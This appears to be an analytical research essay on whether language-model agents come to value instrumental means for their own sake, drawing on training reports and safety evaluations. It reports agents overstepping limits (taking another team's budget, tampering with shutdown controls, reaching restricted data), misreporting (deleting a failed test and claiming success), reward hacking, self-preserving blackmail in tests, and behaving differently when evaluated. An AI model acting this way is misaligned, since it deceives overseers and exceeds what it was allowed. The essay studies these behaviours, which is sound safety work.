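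If broad usefulness only makes a means a candidate for becoming an end, moons should become ends in some agents but not others, depending on some further factor, and stars should almost never become ends. The experimenter could look for that factor by varying the delay before the reward or the scarcity of the tokens. If stars became ends about as often as moons, even this weak version of the claim would be false. The agents in the mazes are already some evidence against it, if they really wanted the keys.

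A negative result could mislead, for example, if the agents had learned 39 separate routines and no general idea of what a moon is for. To check, the experimenter should include some new goals for which moons are useful and see whether the agents fetch moons without further training. If they don't, they never had a general value for the test to detect.

Training with shells might also lead the agent to check every token before taking it, including moons. That would hide an effect that appears in agents trained without shells, so some agents should train on stars and moons alone. The test that Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran could also have missed an effect, because it used the same kind of surplus that the agents had met in training. An agent that passed might still collect keys that were useless for some new reason.

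The test may also be too insensitive to detect a weak desire. To check, the experimenter could give another group of agents a small direct reward for holding one kind of token. If the test doesn't detect an attachment in those agents, then failing to detect one for moons is little evidence that none exists.

Finally, a result from small agents in a grid might not apply to language models, which learn about keys, money and passwords from text before they use any. A version of the experiment for language models should give the tokens invented names, so that any attachment to them has to come from the experiment's training and not from what people have written.

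## Which means are most useful across the tasks that language-model agents are trained on?

Companies choose training tasks to make their language-model agents useful, not to test the breadth hypothesis. We can still estimate from the tasks which means help with most of them. If broad usefulness turns means into ends, agents should come to want these means.

### What agents practise

One detailed public count is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model of that name. Its developers used about 85,000 agent tasks in reinforcement learning:

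| Kind of task | Number | Share | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Finds answers to questions about obscure subjects |
| Software repair | 24,667 | 29% | Fixes a reported problem in a real program |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Solves problems in maths, logic and data science by running code |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Does tasks such as planning a trip that meets a list of conditions |

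For software repair, a good fix makes failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before. For the general tasks, a short program checks the agent's answer, and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Many search questions come with an answer that another agent has verified, and a language model also scores responses against written criteria.

Here too, how broadly useful a skill appears depends on whether we count kinds of task or individual tasks. Skill at searching the web is essential for only one of the four kinds but for 59% of the tasks, whereas skill at running code is essential for two kinds but only 36% of the tasks. The figures also leave out how often training used each task.

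Other developers train agents on a similar mixture. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, command-line tasks and a slide-making task. *SETA* (2026) turns material that people have validated into command-line tasks with automatic checks. *QUEST* (2026) trains agents to research a question and write a report, which a grader scores against a detailed list of criteria.

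Agents also learn to use ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), the computer returns to the same starting state before each attempt, the agent has a limited number of steps, and a program scores what the agent did. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar setup for web pages. The agent gets 20 turns to improve a page and can see how it will look, but can't see the graders, which give it a single reward at the end.

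### Ten candidates

A means can be useful in every task without training doing anything to strengthen its pursuit. The reason lies in how a common training method, called GRPO, assigns credit. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the attempts. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, give the formula:

A = (r − r̄)/(σ + ε)

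Here r is the reward for one attempt, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage, A, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages what the agent did in that attempt.

Suppose an agent tries to repair a program eight times. It succeeds in the four attempts where it reads the log first and fails in the other four. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of about 1 and the failures about −1. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to read the log. Keeping the computer on is necessary for success, but the agent gets no credit for it because the computer stays on in all eight attempts, so this can't explain why some succeed and others fail.

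The table below therefore also shows whether the agent can affect each means during a task. It covers five types of task: software, the command line, web search, computer use and research reports. The shares are rough judgements based on how developers set up and score these tasks, and nobody has measured them.

| Means | Types of task it helps with | Can the agent affect it? | Effect of training |
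|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the checker | 5 of 5, because it determines the score | Yes | Rewards it directly |
| Gathering information | 5 of 5, because instructions leave things out | Yes | Rewards it through success, but step limits discourage excess |
| Getting past a blocked step | 5 of 5, because commands and searches often fail | Yes | Rewards it through success, unless the checker penalises the method |
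| Using more time or computation | 5 of 5, up to a limit | Yes | Rewards it through success, but some developers penalise length |
| Keeping notes | 5 of 5, but mainly in long tasks | Often, though some systems do it automatically | Rewards it through success |
| Getting access or permissions | 2 of 5 (command line and computer use), because most tasks supply the access they require | Sometimes | Rewards it through success |
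| Appearing finished | 2 of 5 (search and research), where a model judges written answers | Yes | Rewards it if it misleads the judge |
| Staying in operation | 5 of 5, because an agent that stops can't finish | Hardly at all | Almost none |
| Delegating to other agents | 0 of 5 in the environments above | Usually not | Almost none |
| Acquiring money | 0 of 5 | Usually not | Almost none |

Delegation may rank too low here. It would help with large software projects and long reports, so a developer who trains agents to manage other agents would have to rank it higher.

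Some evidence suggests that training strengthens the means near the top. Yao and colleagues studied agents that work through a command line, and argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches an agent when to use skills it already has, through habits such as inspecting files before acting, verifying results and dropping an approach that keeps failing. After reinforcement learning, a score based on such habits ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one 74% of the time, up from 64% before. A score based on individual skills, such as using a particular command, does so only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

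This fits the first part of the breadth hypothesis, since training seems to strengthen whatever helps across many tasks. But the habits may partly result from doing well, because an agent has something to verify only if its program works. A habit of inspecting files is also not the same as wanting information for its own sake.

### Why survival and money rank low

Survival and resources are on Bostrom's list of useful means, but they rank low here because the training tasks give agents little chance to gain or lose them. When the computer resets, an agent loses whatever it has gathered, and the next attempt begins whether or not the agent tried to protect itself. If anything, the tasks teach an agent to finish, because an agent with 20 turns does better by submitting a good page on turn 15 than by still working when its turns run out.

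Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a related point with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if it is needed only for a given end, as a foundation is needed for a house to stand. Fourie argues that when an AI pursues an end over a long time in a particular environment, that end makes certain conditions necessary. An agent whose end is to repair a program doesn't need to protect itself if nothing threatens it before the repair is done.

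Money is missing for a simpler reason. In DeepSeek's example of a general task, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary in which the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the hotel. The agent has to stay within the budget and gains nothing by increasing it.

Both could rank higher in the table as tasks change. An agent that works for days may have to save its progress before a machine shuts down, and an agent that runs a small business would be rewarded for making money.

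Passing the checker ranks highest, but this is uninformative when the checker is accurate, because passing it is then the same as doing the task. When the checker is weak, an agent can earn full reward without doing the task. Yao and colleagues examined about 15,000 command-line environments and found at least one problem in more than 60% of them, including weak tests and instructions that didn't match the tests. (Their filter misses some problems and flags some that don't exist.) *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of reward hacking the common failure in training research agents. It adds that developers who release such agents usually don't release a runnable version of the reward, so outsiders can't check what it rewarded.

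When Yao and colleagues trained agents on fewer than 30% of the environments, chosen for quality, and penalised them for getting stuck in loops, the agents improved more than they did with the full collection. So more variety doesn't always improve performance. It may not prevent an attachment to the checker either, because weak checkers can reward the same shortcut in otherwise different tasks.

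### What agents do when they are blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best test of whether agents pursue these means when the means are useless. It tested ten models on seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that gave the agent something on the classic lists or close to them. In one task, the agent could take credits from another team's budget. In others, it could use an account with a higher computing quota, interfere with the controls that were about to shut down its machine, or leave hidden notes for later sessions.

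The researchers created eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each, which makes 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Four of the versions are the most informative:

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help? | Does the official procedure work? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 37 |
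| Yes | Yes | Yes | About 17 |
| Yes | No | Yes | About 1 |

(The last two figures follow from the percentages that the paper reports.)

The bottom two rows come close to a persistence test, because both versions allow the shortcut and only its usefulness differs. Once the shortcut stopped being useful, the agents almost entirely stopped taking it. They can't have been confused about whether it was useful, because confused agents would have kept taking it. This is fairly strong evidence that these models wanted extra budget, computing quota and running time only as means.

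This doesn't rule out a weak attachment. Even when the shortcut was allowed and useful, agents took it in only about 8% of runs, so there was little pursuit to begin with. An agent that mildly liked having spare credits might still not bother to move them. Varying the length of the detour, as in the proposed four-token experiment, might reveal a preference that weak.

The second row shows how much blocked steps contribute to shortcuts. On closer review, 83 shortcuts appeared to serve the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first. One model, GLM-5.1, was still 500 credits short after scaling back its services, so it took them from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle and reported that it was still short. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 took a shortcut in any run, while two Gemini models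 accounted for about two-thirds of all cases.

Telling agents that success was critical didn't change how often they took shortcuts. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report an obstacle reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. The agents were probably looking for an acceptable way to end the task, because being able to file a report wouldn't make an agent stop wanting credits if it valued them for their own sake.

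Agents have behaved similarly on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October 2026 and earlier in which its Claude models reached restricted data, got around the limits of a tool, ran commands on a server, or submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic judged that their impact was minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company classed most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

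The workarounds in these cases served the task, so they don't show that getting past obstacles has become an end. The false tip in Fortune's headline is odder, because it was no use to anyone. Anthropic had asked a small Claude model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. Submitting the form did complete the example, so if anything was an end for that model, it was finishing the task it had made up.

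In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. One model looked for money because it needed to pay for something as a step in the exercise. When it failed to get any, it found a free alternative and continued. A model that wanted money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking.

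Anthropic found no evidence in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which an agent determined to stay in operation would be unlikely to do. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although it has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate. The incidents were selected because a model attacked something, so we can't use them to estimate how often models gather money or access harmlessly.

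### Behaviour that outlasts its use

Two findings look more like means that agents pursue when they no longer help.

The first concerns making work appear finished. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents, using a language model to search for cases where an agent made its work sound more complete or certain than it was. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection, and in 1.9% an agent seriously weakened the review of its work without permission. Both rates were close to zero in sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

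In real use, no training grader rewards the agent for a confident summary, and a user who discovers the missing test will be annoyed. So the agent seems to keep using the means after it has stopped being useful. But the agent may not distinguish real use from training, since a user's approval could look much like a grader's, and an agent with fixed weights would keep the habit either way. Some of these agents may also have been careless rather than misleading.

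Appearing finished is also hard to explain with the breadth hypothesis, because it helps with only two of the five types of task in the table. Software tests don't measure what an agent writes about its work, yet Zhang found the behaviour in software sessions. Perhaps agents learned it from being rated by people, who read summaries more readily than code. If so, it spread from tasks in which people or models judge the answer to other tasks.

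The second finding concerns extra checking, which is useful in nearly every task. DeepSeek's developers noticed that their model often checked its work redundantly in environments it hadn't encountered in training. It sometimes checked for so long that it exceeded the amount of text it could handle, which lowered its scores. This happened even though they had limited the length of its answers during training.

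I think this observation best supports the breadth hypothesis, but it has a simpler explanation. The model may just have been unsure that its work was correct, like Bostrom's agent with the 32 paperclips. To find out which explanation is right, we would have to show the model conclusive proof that its answer was correct and see whether it kept checking.

### Does reinforcement learning increase the pursuit of power?

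If breadth matters, we might expect agents to pursue instrumental goals more as reinforcement learning continues. Yufei He and colleagues built the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to study this question. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) applied it to 16 released versions of the small model OLMo-3-7B-Think, each saved at a different stage of training.

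The benchmark has 76 tasks about things like evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges whether each answer expresses such reasoning. The results rose and then fell:

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
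| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks changed from an instrumental answer to a harmless one, and 3 changed the other way. The score of a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% at the end.

So reinforcement learning doesn't steadily make a model more inclined towards power. But the rewards came from problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in maths and coding. Evading shutdown doesn't help solve these problems, so the breadth hypothesis doesn't predict that training on them would make a model inclined to do it. A fairer test would use an agent trained on tasks where access and computing time help.

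The measurements are also unreliable. Two judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so later versions might have scored lower if they reasoned for longer and ran out of space. A model can also describe a plan to evade shutdown without any tendency to carry it out, so the benchmark can't show whether the model wants anything for its own sake.

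### Planning, imitation or principles?

Planning explains most of what agents did in the tests with shortcuts. The agents tried to finish the task by the official procedure, found it blocked and looked for another way. They could do this without having learned to value budgets or access in general, since a capable model can work out that 500 credits will cover a 500-credit shortfall.

Anthropic also describes tests in which models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. Planning doesn't explain this behavior, and usefulness across training tasks is a poor explanation too, because none of the five types of task obviously rewards it.

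Imitation of human writing may be a better explanation, especially for why models seek survival. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct up to 96% of the time in some scenarios. The tests simulated companies where the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Anthropic also says newer models no longer behave this way.

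If Anthropic is right, the model protected itself even though its training tasks had hardly ever rewarded it for doing so. In the shared-weight model, self-protection would then have a starting value above zero. Imitation also helps explain why blackmail was so common in a dramatic story about replacement while shortcuts were rare in tests that resembled office work, although the models and temptations also differed. However, when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added existential language to their tasks, the number of shortcuts went from 4 to 3, so a threatening tone alone isn't enough to make shortcuts more common.

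Training a model to follow written principles can make it seem more or less attached to a means than it is. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The likelier reason is that Anthropic had trained it to do the right thing, but someone who saw only its actions might conclude that it wanted influence for its own sake. Such training can also hide an attachment. A model may leave spare credits alone because training never made it want them, or because later training taught it not to take them even though it still wants them. Comparing versions from before and after that later training would help to show which explanation is right.

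Test results may also misrepresent what agents do in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six handled them worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its behaviour, and telling it a false purpose made its behaviour worse.

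The models may have been trying to do whatever the test rewarded and sometimes guessed wrong, which would fit the high rank of passing the checker. But a model that wanted to be helpful would also use a statement of purpose, to learn what people want from it. A tester could separate these explanations by telling the model that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents. The tester could then add that nobody will score the answer. A model that wants to be helpful should do what the user wants, and one that seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else should stop seeking it. If a model still did what the grader would have rewarded, even in forms it had never practised, passing the checker would be the strongest candidate for an end in the table.
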